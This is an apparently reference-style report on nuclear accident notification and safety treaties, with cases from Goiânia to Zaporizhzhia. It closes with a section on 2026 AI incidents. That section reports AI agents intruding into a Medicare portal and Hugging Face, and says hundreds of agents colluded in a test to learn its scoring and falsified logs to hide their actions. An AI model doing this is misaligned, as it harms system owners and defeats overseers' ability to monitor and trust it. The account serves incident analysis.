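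The IAEA keeps a register called the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), where governments list the help they could offer, such as teams that search for lost radioactive sources, laboratories that measure contamination, or hospitals that can treat radiation injuries. Some of this help is sent to the scene, and some is advice or analysis provided from home. More than 30 countries have registered. The register puts into practice the clause on telling the agency in advance what a country could spare, but a registered government can still refuse a request.

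The agency tests the arrangements in exercises called ConvEx, short for convention exercises. The simplest check whether contact points answer messages, and others practise particular tasks, such as arranging assistance. The largest take place every few years and simulate a severe accident from start to finish. In June 2025 Romania hosted a 36-hour exercise based on an imaginary accident at its Cernavodă plant, and more than 75 countries took part. Officials from the competent authorities also meet in Vienna every two years to review what went wrong in exercises and real events. The exercises cannot test whether a government would report a real accident, because the host has agreed in advance to take part.

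### Goiânia, 1987

Brazil made the first request under the Assistance Convention, after an accident with a radiotherapy machine. On 13 September 1987 two men looking for scrap metal took the machine apart in an abandoned clinic in the city of Goiânia. They sold the part that held the radioactive source to a scrapyard. The source contained caesium-137 powder that glowed blue in the dark, and the scrapyard's owner gave some of it to relatives and friends.

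Officials did not know about the accident for two weeks. The clinic had moved to another building and left the machine behind without telling the regulator. On 28 September the scrapyard owner's wife, who suspected the powder was making people ill, took it to a health centre by bus. The next day a physicist with a borrowed detector found that it was radioactive. The authorities then examined about 112,000 people, many of them in a football stadium, and found that 249 were contaminated. Four people died within weeks.

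The Notification Convention covers radioactive sources for medical use, so it covered the machine. But Goiânia lies deep inside Brazil, and nothing suggested that a harmful release would cross a border, so Brazil had no duty to tell anyone. It needed doctors who had treated radiation injuries and specialists who could measure doses, and it asked for help at the beginning of October. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the agency and several countries provided it, some through the agency and others directly. Soviet doctors who had treated the Chernobyl firefighters the year before were among those who came.

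Brazil was not a party to the Assistance Convention at the time. It had signed in September 1986 but did not ratify until December 1990, and the IAEA's list records no declaration that it would apply the convention provisionally. This evidently did not deter governments from sending help, either then or in later emergencies. The IAEA Bulletin names nine more before mid-1998 in which the agency coordinated assistance, and notes that it did so whether or not the country had signed. According to the agency's membership lists, El Salvador, Estonia, Georgia and Venezuela had not joined when they received help.

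No monitoring network abroad could have detected the accident in Goiânia, because no significant amount of caesium became airborne. Most requests for assistance since then have concerned similar accidents, involving lost or stolen radioactive sources or faulty medical and industrial equipment, which only the affected country can report. It usually has good reason to do so, because it wants help and the accident rarely embarrasses it in front of its neighbours. This is partly why the Assistance Convention has a good record. It is unclear how much of the help would have come without the convention, since countries outside it were treated the same way. But the convention gave the agency a mandate and staff to match requests with offers, for which Sweden and its neighbours had needed their own treaty in 1963.

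### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), informed the government within minutes. The prime minister declared a nuclear emergency at 7:03 p.m., a little over four hours after the earthquake, and Japanese officials told the IAEA about the alert the same evening. At that point little or no radioactive material had escaped.

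Judged by the first message, the system worked, but it is less clear that the convention required the message. The convention covers reactors and a release was likely, but Japan is an island country, and the nearest foreign territory was hundreds of kilometres away. Doses outside Japan turned out to be very low. A government that wanted to wait could have argued that no other state faced a significant release. Japan did not look for a reason to wait, though it could hardly have stayed silent for long, because television crews were filming the plant by the next day, when a hydrogen explosion destroyed the roof of the first reactor building.

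Japan did much worse at sharing information after that. Within days the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, complained publicly that it was not sending enough information quickly enough, and he flew to Tokyo to ask for more. Three reactor cores had melted, the first on the night of 11 March, but TEPCO did not acknowledge a meltdown until May. Investigators appointed by the company reported in 2016 that its president had told staff not to use the term in public. The Japanese regulator rated the accident at 5 on the international scale on 18 March and raised the rating to 7 on 12 April. On 14 March Japan's science ministry gave the American military computer forecasts of where the wind would carry radioactive material, but it did not publish them until 23 March.

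The convention cannot make an operator understand its own reactors. Much of the delay in the first weeks at Fukushima came from honest ignorance, because instruments had lost power and nobody could look inside the reactors. Ignorance does not explain the avoidance of the word "meltdown", which shows how a state can comply with the duty to notify while people below the government hold back the most important fact.

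Japan was also slow to warn its neighbours of a decision it had time to consider. On 4 April TEPCO began pumping more than 10,000 tonnes of weakly radioactive water into the sea to make room for more dangerous water. South Korea complained that Japan had not told it beforehand. The water contained little radioactivity compared with what had already leaked, and Japanese officials could say that it posed no significant danger to another country. The release still damaged trust, and the dispute concerned the meaning of "significant", the word the Swiss expert had wanted to define in 1986.

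Independent monitoring had improved since Chernobyl. The organisation that prepares for the nuclear test ban treaty, also in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of stations that detect radioactive particles. These stations traced the cloud across the Pacific and, within about two weeks, around the northern hemisphere. If Japan had kept silent, other governments would still have known of a reactor accident within days. But only people in Japan could have told them that the spent fuel pools were in danger or when the next venting was due. Foreign embassies in Tokyo had to decide whether to evacuate their citizens, and monitoring data could not have replaced Japan's reports, even though those reports were incomplete.

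### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations from Italy to Norway detected ruthenium-106, which forms in reactor fuel and is not normally present in the air. They found no other reactor products with it, which ruled out a damaged reactor and suggested that the source was a plant that handles used fuel or a factory that makes radioactive sources.

The stations belonged to an informal group of laboratories that had exchanged measurements since the 1980s. Within days German officials suggested that the cloud had come from the southern Urals. The IAEA asked its members for data and for reports of any event that could explain the cloud. About 40 countries replied, but none reported a source. In November the French radiation protection institute calculated that a very large amount had escaped somewhere between the Volga and the Urals in the last week of September.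 It judged the levels in Europe harmless, but said the authorities should have protected people within a few kilometres of the source and checked food over a wider area.

On 20 November Russia's weather service published measurements from its stations in the southern Urals. One station, near the Mayak plant, which reprocesses used nuclear fuel, had recorded ruthenium in late September at almost a thousand times the previous month's level. A Russian state body therefore had evidence of a release for several weeks while foreign scientists were trying to locate it. Rosatom, the state company that runs Mayak, denied any accident at its plants. Its investigators suggested that a satellite had burnt up in the atmosphere, although the IAEA had found no record of a satellite carrying ruthenium coming down. Russia has never accepted the 2019 conclusion of a large group of European scientists that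 the release most likely happened at Mayak, possibly during an attempt to make a strong radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy.

Russia may not have broken the Notification Convention. If the release came from Mayak, the convention covered the plant, and the material certainly crossed borders. But the release also had to be capable of having "radiological safety significance" for another state, and the nearest one, Kazakhstan, is roughly 200 kilometres away. The French estimate, which Russia's critics quote most, put the area that needed protection at a few kilometres. Russia could therefore have kept silent about a serious accident on its own soil without violating the text. The Italian, Austrian and Swiss proposal of 1986 might not have required notification either, since there is no public sign that the Russian authorities took emergency measures at home.

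Almost everything known about this accident came from independent monitoring. The IAEA still helped by collecting measurements from countries outside the European group and putting the same question to all its members on the same day. In 1986, delegates had dropped a clause that would have required countries affected by an accident to exchange information about its effects. When West Germany signed that year, it declared that affected countries should still share this information, and it hoped others would do so. In 2017 countries shared it voluntarily, which was enough to identify the region where the accident happened, but no country admitted to it.

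### The explosion at Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed five Rosatom specialists at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast. The defence ministry said a liquid-fuelled rocket engine had exploded and radiation was normal. The city administration of Severodvinsk, about 30 kilometres away, reported on its website that radiation had risen briefly, then removed the report. Two days after the explosion, Rosatom said the dead had been working on an "isotope power source" for a rocket. Russia's weather service later said radiation in Severodvinsk had reached four to sixteen times the normal level. Staff at the hospital in Arkhangelsk who treated some of the injured told reporters that nobody had warned them about contamination.

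Later in August the weather service named the substances it had found. Some of them, such as strontium-91, decay within hours or days, so nuclear fission must have taken place shortly before or during the explosion. An isotope battery, which only uses the heat of decay, would not have produced them. American officials believed the accident involved a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor.

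The Notification Convention covers every reactor "wherever located", which arguably includes a reactor in a missile, regardless of the rules on warheads. If the device was an isotope power source, as Rosatom said, the convention did not cover it, because the text mentions such sources only in spacecraft. Russia had no duty to notify others in either case, because the nearest foreign border, Finland's, is more than 400 kilometres away and no neighbour measured anything that could harm its people.

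Monitoring abroad was much less useful here than it had been for the ruthenium. Within days of the explosion, several Russian stations in the test ban network stopped sending data to Vienna. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary, which was correct because the test ban treaty is not in force. Norway, the closest foreign country to the site after Finland, detected a tiny amount of radioactive iodine but could not firmly link it to the accident. The outside world learned of the accident mainly from seismic signals, satellite pictures, a local website and Russian journalists. Foreign filters can completely miss a release much smaller than Chernobyl's. The people most at risk from this one were the hospital's own doctors, who had no claim under a treaty between states.

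### Nuclear sites in wartime

Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl site on 24 February 2022 and the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, on 4 March. Ukraine told the IAEA about both within hours. It had a strong incentive to do so, because it wanted international pressure on Russia. Neither event released radioactive material on a scale that the Notification Convention covers, so Ukraine again reported more than the convention required.

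The drafters did not settle who must report an accident at a plant like Zaporizhzhia. The duty to report covers facilities under a state's "jurisdiction or control". Ukraine owns the plant and is still its lawful regulator in the eyes of most countries, but Russian forces control it and a Russian company runs it. Both states are parties to the convention, so on a literal reading both would have to report a serious release. They would probably send conflicting accounts, each blaming the other.

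The IAEA has dealt with this by stationing its own staff at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022 and at Ukraine's other nuclear plants and Chernobyl since January 2023. On 14 February 2025 a drone struck the steel shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor. The agency's team there heard the explosion, and within hours the agency could tell governments that radiation levels outside had not risen. Ukraine said the drone was Russian, and Russia denied it. From 23 September 2025 Zaporizhzhia went without outside electricity for a month, by far its longest such period, and relied on diesel generators to cool its fuel. In January 2026 attacks on the Ukrainian grid briefly cut outside power to Chernobyl as well. In each case the agency could report what its own staff had seen instead of choosing between the two governments' versions. Neither convention gives the agency a right to be at these sites,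 and its staff are there by agreement with Ukraine and, at occupied Zaporizhzhia, with Russia's consent.

Ukraine has also asked for assistance, and other governments have sent generators, radiation monitors, protective equipment and medical supplies through the IAEA. The agency's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) has a section on this work. According to the yearbook article *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, states meeting to discuss reactor safety recalled both 1986 conventions, and several said they were updating their preparations with a focus on cross-border effects.

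The agency had less information in Iran than in Ukraine, where its own staff could describe the condition of damaged buildings. On 2 March 2026, after military attacks in Iran, its Director General told a special session of the Board that the emergency centre was collecting information despite the conflict's limits on communications. The agency had put the regional monitoring network on alert, and the network had so far found no radiation above the usual background (IAEA, 2026). In June the IAEA told the Board that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February. It had staff ready to travel to the region if an accident happened. Radiation readings from neighbouring countries could show that no large cloud was moving towards them, but not the condition of the damaged buildings in Iran.

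### Whether the system works

The IAEA defends the system mostly by pointing to its routine work. It argues that contact points answer, most governments report even harmless events early, exercises reveal faults before an accident does, and countries with no specialists of their own can obtain them. The early cases support this. In 1988 the Soviet Union told the agency that it would invoke the Notification Convention if its failing satellite Cosmos 1900 came down dangerously. In the early 1990s an incident at the Leningrad plant in Sosnovyi Bor, near St Petersburg, alarmed people abroad, and the agency's centre collected and assessed the details and passed them to governments and journalists. The Soviet authorities had concealed a 1975 accident at the same plant even from the staff at Chernobyl.

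The treaties are only part of the reason for this change. The Soviet Union was opening up anyway, and it later dissolved. Monitoring networks had grown after Chernobyl, and a government that knows others will detect a large release has good reason to announce it first. The conventions added two things that did not exist on 28 April 1986, a known office to call and a habit of calling it, so that a willing government loses no time.

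Critics say the system fails when a state wants to stay silent. Mauritius complained in 1992, as India and others had, that the duty to notify leaves out weapons. Mayak and Nyonoksa have since provided better examples of the failure than anyone had in 1986, and the critics are right that neither the text nor the IAEA could make Russia explain either event. But the penalty they usually propose for breaking the duty would not have applied, since Russia probably did not break it. The IAEA still urges its remaining members to join both conventions, as a 2025 IAEA report confirms, but wider membership would not have helped either, because Russia has been a party from the start.

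A lower threshold for notification might have made a difference. The European Community adopted one in December 1987, requiring its members to notify each other whenever they take widespread measures to protect the public in a radiological emergency. This is close to the rule that Italy, Austria and Switzerland had failed to get in Vienna sixteen months earlier. Members must also tell each other about unusual radiation levels that could harm public health, whatever the source, but none of these rules apply to Russia.

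## Reforms of reactor safety cooperation after 1986

The two conventions of 1986 did not make reactors safer. Governments did not adopt a treaty on preventing accidents until June 1994. It entered into force on 24 October 1996, ten and a half years after the explosion, while the Notification Convention had done so within about six months. In the meantime, governments and plant operators tried several measures that were not legally binding.

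### Safety codes, visiting experts and a severity scale

The IAEA already had five safety codes for power reactors, covering government organisation, siting, design, operation and quality assurance, along with 55 more detailed guides. In June 1988 it approved a revised set that included new basic safety principles, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA. The codes remained recommendations. *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (Washington, 1997) notes that they helped countries new to nuclear power but offered little to experienced ones, which included the Soviet Union.

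Expert visits expanded faster. The agency had created Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs) in 1982, and they made 13 visits between 1983 and 1986. They made 10 in 1987, and before the year ended governments had asked for 12 to 15 more. Teams still come only by invitation. A team usually has ten to twelve members, most of them from power plants and regulators in other countries, and members typically have at least ten years' experience. They spend up to three weeks reading the plant's records, watching staff work and interviewing them. They discuss their findings with the staff, then send a report to the national authorities.

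Some teams have advised that it would be imprudent to keep a reactor running without improvements. The government still decides what to do. Washington cites complaints that governments ignored many recommendations because they wanted their reactors declared safe more than they wanted advice. One critic, Jack Barkenbus, proposed that the agency refuse any invitation unless the government agreed to a return visit within a year or two. Follow-up visits have since become normal, and the agency keeps a database of results going back to 1991.

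In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale, which rates events from 0 to 7. France and Japan already had their own scales. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. An event can be rated for its effects on people outside the plant, for damage inside it, or for the loss of safety systems even if nothing escaped. Three Mile Island is rated 5 because its core melted, although it released very little radioactive material. The scale helps journalists and the public compare events, but each government rates its own accidents, and a high rating does not oblige anyone to act.

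### The operators' association

After Three Mile Island, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, because they feared that an accident at the worst plant would turn the public against all the others. Chernobyl showed that this could happen across borders too. Heads of power companies from both blocs met in Paris in October 1987, and in May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow, with regional centres there and in Atlanta, Paris and Tokyo. Soviet and American plant managers had thus agreed to let each other into their plants before the Berlin Wall fell. WANO's first chairman was Walter Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity generator.

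WANO teams review plants much as OSARTs do, but they answer to the operators and keep their reports confidential. By about 2010 they had visited every member's plant at least once, and after Fukushima the members agreed to a review roughly every four years. Confidentiality makes it easier for a plant manager to admit mistakes to a colleague from abroad, but it also prevents people living nearby or across a border from finding out which plants did badly.

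### The liability protocol

Governments had left compensation out of the 1986 negotiations. Two older treaties covered it: the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members were mostly Western European, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which was open to all countries. Both make a plant's operator pay for damage in other member countries, up to a limit, even if nobody was at fault. A protocol of 21 September 1988 linked the two, so that victims in a member country of one treaty could claim against an operator in a member country of the other.

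Negotiators had been trying to connect the two nuclear liability treaties for 25 years, and the work had resumed before Chernobyl. The result would not have helped Swedish reindeer herders, because the Soviet Union belonged to neither treaty. In January 1989, 272 of the world's 414 power reactors were outside both, including all 56 Soviet ones. No government ever took the Soviet Union to court over the fallout. In 1997, delegates from 80 states met to amend the Vienna Convention. According to the IAEA Bulletin, they set the operator's liability limit at roughly $400 million and adopted a further convention under which governments contribute additional money.

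### Negotiating the Convention on Nuclear Safety

People had suggested a reactor safety treaty as early as the 1960s, and Gorbachev called for an international regime of reactor safety in May 1986. Serious work began only when Eastern Europe opened up and Western engineers could inspect Soviet-designed plants. After reunification, Germany closed the reactors at Greifswald in the former East Germany because bringing them up to Western standards would have cost too much. In 1990 the members of the European Community asked the IAEA to hold a conference on the future of nuclear safety.

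The conference met in Vienna from 2 to 6 September 1991. Its president, the German environment minister Klaus Töpfer, proposed a convention. The delegates cautiously recognised the "potential value" of moving step by step towards one, but repeated that safety "should be primarily enforced at national levels". The IAEA's General Conference supported the idea later that month, and in December a group of 36 experts advised starting work at once. A larger group, open to all member states, met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994. Z. Domaratzki of Canada's nuclear regulator chaired it, and around 100 experts from some 50 countries took part.

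As in 1986, the experts worked from an existing text, adopting as their technical basis the IAEA's *Safety Fundamentals*, which listed principles that regulators already agreed on. They needed two years mainly because they disagreed about which facilities to include and who would check compliance. In the volume by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, the group's secretary, describes two camps. Countries with few or no nuclear plants, most of them European, wanted to cover research reactors, waste and the rest of the fuel cycle, with detailed annexes. Some also wanted compulsory IAEA inspections. Countries with large nuclear programmes wanted a short text of general principles for power plants alone.

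The second camp won in May 1993, when the experts agreed to limit the convention to civil nuclear power plants in return for a promise to negotiate a separate agreement on waste. The final text covers only "land-based" civil plants, so it leaves out naval reactors and floating power stations, such as the one Russia has moored in the Arctic port of Pevek. The nuclear powers had agreed in 1986 to tell other countries about submarine accidents, but they were unwilling to report every three years on how they ran submarine reactors.

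The experts needed a method of checking that did not contradict the principle of national responsibility. They argued that a government's own interest in avoiding an accident, reinforced by pressure from other governments with reactors, would work better than outside control. They called the result an incentive convention. IAEA lawyers admit that the drafters made up the term and that it had no precise legal meaning.

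China and most developing countries considered help with improving reactors an essential part of the convention. The main Western countries feared that a clause on this would oblige them to provide such help, possibly to states that had not accepted the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. The adopted text mentions technical cooperation "where appropriate" and obliges no country to pay for it.

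Representatives of 84 countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety without a vote on 17 June 1994, as Jankowitsch and Flakus report in *International convention on nuclear safety*. It needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, including 17 from states with at least one reactor that had operated, whereas the Notification Convention had needed only three states of any kind. The drafters thought a safety treaty would mean little until about half the countries with nuclear power had joined. The higher threshold partly explains why the convention took two years to enter into force.

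In September 1997 governments kept the promise about waste by adopting a treaty on the safe handling of used fuel and radioactive waste, usually called the Joint Convention. It entered into force in 2001 and uses the same system of reports and reviews. It covers military waste only once a state has moved it permanently into civilian hands or chosen to declare it. It covers used fuel at a reprocessing plant only if the state declares it, so the government can decide whether the treaty applies to much of the work at a site like Mayak. Several countries improved how they handled waste or used fuel in the months before the first review meeting, apparently because they knew they would have to describe it.

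### What the convention requires

Each member must have safety laws, a licensing system and inspectors with power to suspend or revoke a licence. Its regulator must be effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. Operators must assess a plant's safety before it starts and throughout its life, and staff must practise emergency plans. Even before any accident, a government must give neighbouring countries the information they need for their own emergency planning. The negotiators of 1986 had dropped a much weaker version of this duty.

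Most of these duties require only "appropriate steps", and the convention does not refer to the IAEA's detailed standards. The agency says fixed standards would have become outdated and held back safety improvements. Some governments also suspected that any standards everyone could accept would be lower than their own. A member that departs from the IAEA's standards can expect other members to ask whether its own rules protect people equally well.

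Article 6 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers existing plants, mattered most in the early 1990s. A government must review the safety of these plants as soon as possible and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If it cannot bring a plant up to the required level, it should plan to shut the plant down "as soon as practically possible", though it may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects. According to Washington, the negotiators softened this wording because some countries said they could not afford to close reactors without compensation. A government that needed the electricity could therefore keep an unsafe plant open for years without clearly breaking the convention.

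The convention requires members that disagree about its meaning to consult each other at a meeting of the parties. Unlike the 1986 conventions, it does not send disputes to a court or an arbitrator.

### How a review works

About every three years, each member writes a national report on how it has carried out each article. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and INPO, the industry's own body, prepared the American report for 2026, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). Members read one another's reports and send written questions, which the reporting country must answer before the meeting.

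At the meeting in Vienna, the members divide into groups (seven in 2026) that mix countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. Each country presents its report to its group and answers more questions. The group then agrees by consensus on a review of that country. The review can include good practices for other countries to copy, areas of good performance, suggestions, and challenges, meaning problems the country has to work on. In the second week, all the members meet to discuss problems that came up in several groups, and they adopt a public summary by consensus.

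The latest meeting took place from 13 to 24 April 2026. The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety gives unusually frank figures on who did the work:

| Step | What the 98 members did |
|---|---|
| National report, due 1 September 2025 | 13 sent none and 11 sent theirs late |
| Written questions, due 15 December 2025 | 33 asked none; the others asked 5,481 |
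| Written answers, due 16 March 2026 | 156 came late and 79 never came |
| Review meeting | 11 stayed away and 8 more gave no presentation |

None of the 13 countries that sent no report has a nuclear power plant, which makes their absence less worrying. But China, which has one of the world's largest and fastest-growing nuclear programmes, sent its report late. Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, was one of three countries that answered none of the written questions they received.

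Iran is missing from the table because it has never joined, although its plant at Bushehr has produced electricity since 2011. When India ratified in 2005, every state with a working nuclear power plant was a member.

### What the review meetings found

The first meeting, in 1999, gave a general picture of what members were doing. The second, in 2002, drew about three times as many delegates, who looked at what had changed since the first. In April 2005 the members concluded that everyone present was complying with the convention. Over the same years more members began to publish their reports, though the discussions stayed confidential.

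Funding and staffing problems recur. In 2017, when 79 countries sent reports, delegates discussed shortages of money and staff, ageing plants and emergency planning across borders, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA calls for ‘commitment and vigilance’ on safety*. In 2026 they listed an ageing workforce and unstable funding for regulators, along with extreme weather, unreliable suppliers and the use of artificial intelligence in safety work. Other countries can point out that a regulator is short of engineers, but they can do little to fill the gap.

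The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its members to hold review meetings no more than three years apart. Because of the pandemic, members postponed the eighth meeting and merged it with the ninth in 2023, six years after the previous review in 2017. The next meeting was in 2026.

In 2026 the groups identified 22 good practices, 207 areas of good performance and 164 challenges. They made 57 suggestions, fewer than one for each country that gave a presentation. The members noted that the groups had judged by different methods, despite checklists meant to prevent this.

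Outsiders learn about individual verdicts mostly from the countries concerned. ENSI (2026), the Swiss regulator, reported four areas of good performance and one challenge, the long-term supply of technical experts. VATESI, the Lithuanian regulator, announced in *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that all participants agreed the country was properly fulfilling its obligations. Vietnam, which is restarting its nuclear power programme, said that it had acted on most of the recommendations it had received earlier, but that it still had no way of assessing safety culture and had not finished its national radiation monitoring network (VietnamPlus, *Vietnam reaffirms commitment to peaceful nuclear energy development*). Only 12 countries had put their reports on the IAEA's public website by the time of the meeting. The other reports were to follow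 90 days later unless the country concerned objected.

The war in Ukraine has strained the system further. Ukraine told the 2026 meeting that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of the Zaporizhzhia plant, and Russia tried to report on the plant as its own. Britain asked the meeting to reject this, arguing that a state cannot report on a plant it neither lawfully owns nor regulates (UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026)). The members' summary names neither Ukraine nor Russia in its account of the problem and mentions the disagreement in a footnote. Since members adopt the summary by consensus, Russia could have blocked anything stronger.

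### Western money for Soviet-designed reactors

After 1991 Western governments worried most about the RBMK and the oldest version of the Soviet pressurised-water reactor, which had weak emergency cooling and no full containment building. The countries that had these reactors were short of money and badly needed the electricity.

At their Munich summit in July 1992, the G7 leaders agreed on a programme of urgent repairs, training and support for regulators. The European Union and the United States paid the largest shares. Several governments also paid into a Nuclear Safety Account, which the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) opened in 1993. Western commitments had reached about $2 billion by the end of the decade, and EU spending in the former Soviet states alone came to about €1.3 billion by 2006. The money bought fire protection, backup power, training simulators, better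 instruments and written emergency procedures. In 1998 the EU's auditors criticised long delays in spending it.

These programmes made reactors safer to operate, but recipients sometimes used the improvements as a reason to keep the reactors open. The EBRD therefore made its grants conditional. In return for grants in 1993 and 1994, Bulgaria agreed to close its four oldest reactors at Kozloduy, and Lithuania agreed to limit the life of its two RBMKs at Ignalina. Bulgaria postponed its closures, and both countries closed the reactors only when the EU made this a condition of membership. Lithuania shut its units at the end of 2004 and 2009, although Ignalina supplied most of its electricity. Bulgaria shut two at the end of 2002 and two at the end of 2006. Slovakia closed two old reactors at Bohunice in 2006 and 2008. The EU set aside about €3.8 billion up to 2020 to help the three countries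 dismantle the plants and replace the power.

The Soviet government put Chernobyl's three undamaged reactors back into service by the end of 1987. A turbine fire permanently shut down reactor 2 in 1991. Ukraine's parliament had decided to close the plant, but reversed the decision in 1993 because of an energy shortage. In December 1995 Ukraine signed a memorandum with the G7 and the European Commission, agreeing to close the plant by 2000 in return for about $500 million in grants and $1.8 billion in loans. It shut reactor 1 in November 1996 and reactor 3, the last one operating, on 15 December 2000, more than fourteen years after the explosion.

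Ukraine also expected the West to help it finish two newer reactors to replace the lost power. The EBRD approved a loan a week before the closure, but Ukraine later rejected the terms and completed the reactors with other money. Foreign donors separately financed the new steel shelter over the destroyed reactor. Russia, which was not seeking EU membership, modified its RBMKs and extended their licences, and seven were still running in 2025.

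### The attempt to tighten the convention after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident in 2011 led some members to ask for stricter rules on how reactors are built. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. Governments would also have had to apply this objective to existing plants when looking for improvements.

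In April 2014 the review meeting voted to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference. The United States and Russia were among its opponents. Applying the objective to reactors built in the 1970s could have been very expensive. American officials also argued that members would have followed different rules for years, because an amendment needs ratification by three quarters of the members and then binds only those that have ratified it.

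The conference met on 9 February 2015, did not reach consensus on the amendment, and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety that day. The declaration keeps most of the Swiss objective for new plants. Its principles for existing plants are regular safety assessments and timely "reasonably practicable" improvements. It is not legally binding, but the members agreed to report on it in later reviews.

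In 2026 the members reaffirmed the declaration and said that the national reports confirmed "continued alignment" with its principles. The United Arab Emirates cited the principles in its report, according to WAM's *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear safety at International Review Meeting* (2026). All four of its reactors have started since 2020, so it had little difficulty meeting rules written for new plants. Countries with old reactors have to do much more to meet the principles, and the words "reasonably practicable" let their governments decide how much to spend.

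The EU had already written the objective into law in July 2014, when it amended its nuclear safety directive. The amended directive requires new reactors to meet the objective and uses it as the reference for improving existing ones.

### Whether peer review works without sanctions

Supporters of peer review can point to its membership, which includes almost every country with nuclear power, even rivals that agree on very little else. In 1993 the countries with large nuclear programmes would not accept compulsory inspections, and a treaty requiring them would probably have left out the reactors it was meant for. Writing a national report also makes a regulator examine its own system, whatever other governments say about it. The IAEA's lawyers wrote in 2006 that the early pessimism about the reviews had been "proven ill-founded". Their evidence was mainly that more delegates came and that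 members had become more open, which does not show that reactors had become safer. The lawyers also worked for the organisation that runs the meetings.

Washington's explanation of why peer pressure should work draws on medicine and science, where researchers who present poor data can lose grants, promotions and their colleagues' respect. The Vienna reviews are similarly collegial, but a government has far less to lose in them. The discussion is confidential, the country under review helps decide its own verdict, and the public summary does not identify the worst reactors.

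Japan is the critics' best example. Its nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, although the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires an effective separation. Japan took part in four review meetings between 1999 and 2008 without changing this. A team of foreign regulators that the IAEA sent in 2007 found the regulator independent enough in practice and suggested that the law could make this clearer. These reviews did not penalise Japan for the poor arrangement, and they gave its government something to cite in defence of it. After the Fukushima accident, a Japanese parliamentary commission concluded that the regulators had been captured by the industry they supervised. Japan set up an independent regulator in September 2012.

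No plausible fine would have persuaded Lithuania to give up most of its electricity, and trade sanctions would have made the power harder to replace. Lithuania closed its reactors when other governments paid for replacement power and offered something it wanted more. Peer review helps regulators that want to improve but do not know how, and most of the 2026 findings concern such cases. It has little effect on a government that knows what is wrong but has decided it cannot afford to fix it.

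Armenia closed its Soviet-designed plant at Metsamor after the earthquake of December 1988, and reopened it in 1995 because it had gone through several winters with only a few hours of electricity a day. The EU later offered about €100 million towards closing it again, far less than a replacement would have cost, and could not offer Armenia membership. The reactor was still running in 2025. Armenia has joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, submits its reports and attended the 2026 meeting.

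## The AI incidents of 2026 and the US–China incident channel

No treaty like the two 1986 nuclear accident conventions covers artificial intelligence, so no government has a treaty duty to warn others when an AI system gets out of control. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents built by two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, entered computer systems without the owners' permission. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using software and the internet, with little or no supervision. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but they had begun discussing AI before any of these events became public.

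### Who knew what, and when

Three sets of intrusions crossed the boundary of a company or a country in ways that became public:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | The Australian government on 10 September |
| OpenAI agents in the systems of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
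| Anthropic models in the systems of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | The public on 30 July |

Hugging Face, an American company, runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The attack on it began as an OpenAI test of how well the company's own agents could hack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

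OpenAI understood its own part in the attack on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents falsified logs to hide their activity, which may be one reason why OpenAI took a week to understand its part.

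The intrusion into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is the clearest case of an American company's agent entering a foreign government's system. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later. That is about thirty times as long as the almost 68 hours the Soviet government took to announce the Chernobyl accident, although the intrusion did far less harm. AFP's account in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and VOA's account both mention the breach of a government portal, but neither mentions stolen patient records.

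OpenAI either discovered its agent's intrusion only shortly before 10 September, more than eleven weeks after it happened, or discovered it earlier and waited to report it. Waiting would be worse conduct, but failing to notice is a bigger problem for any warning system, because nobody can report an event they have missed. From 20 July, 52 days before Australia heard, OpenAI also had a strong reason to search its records for similar cases.

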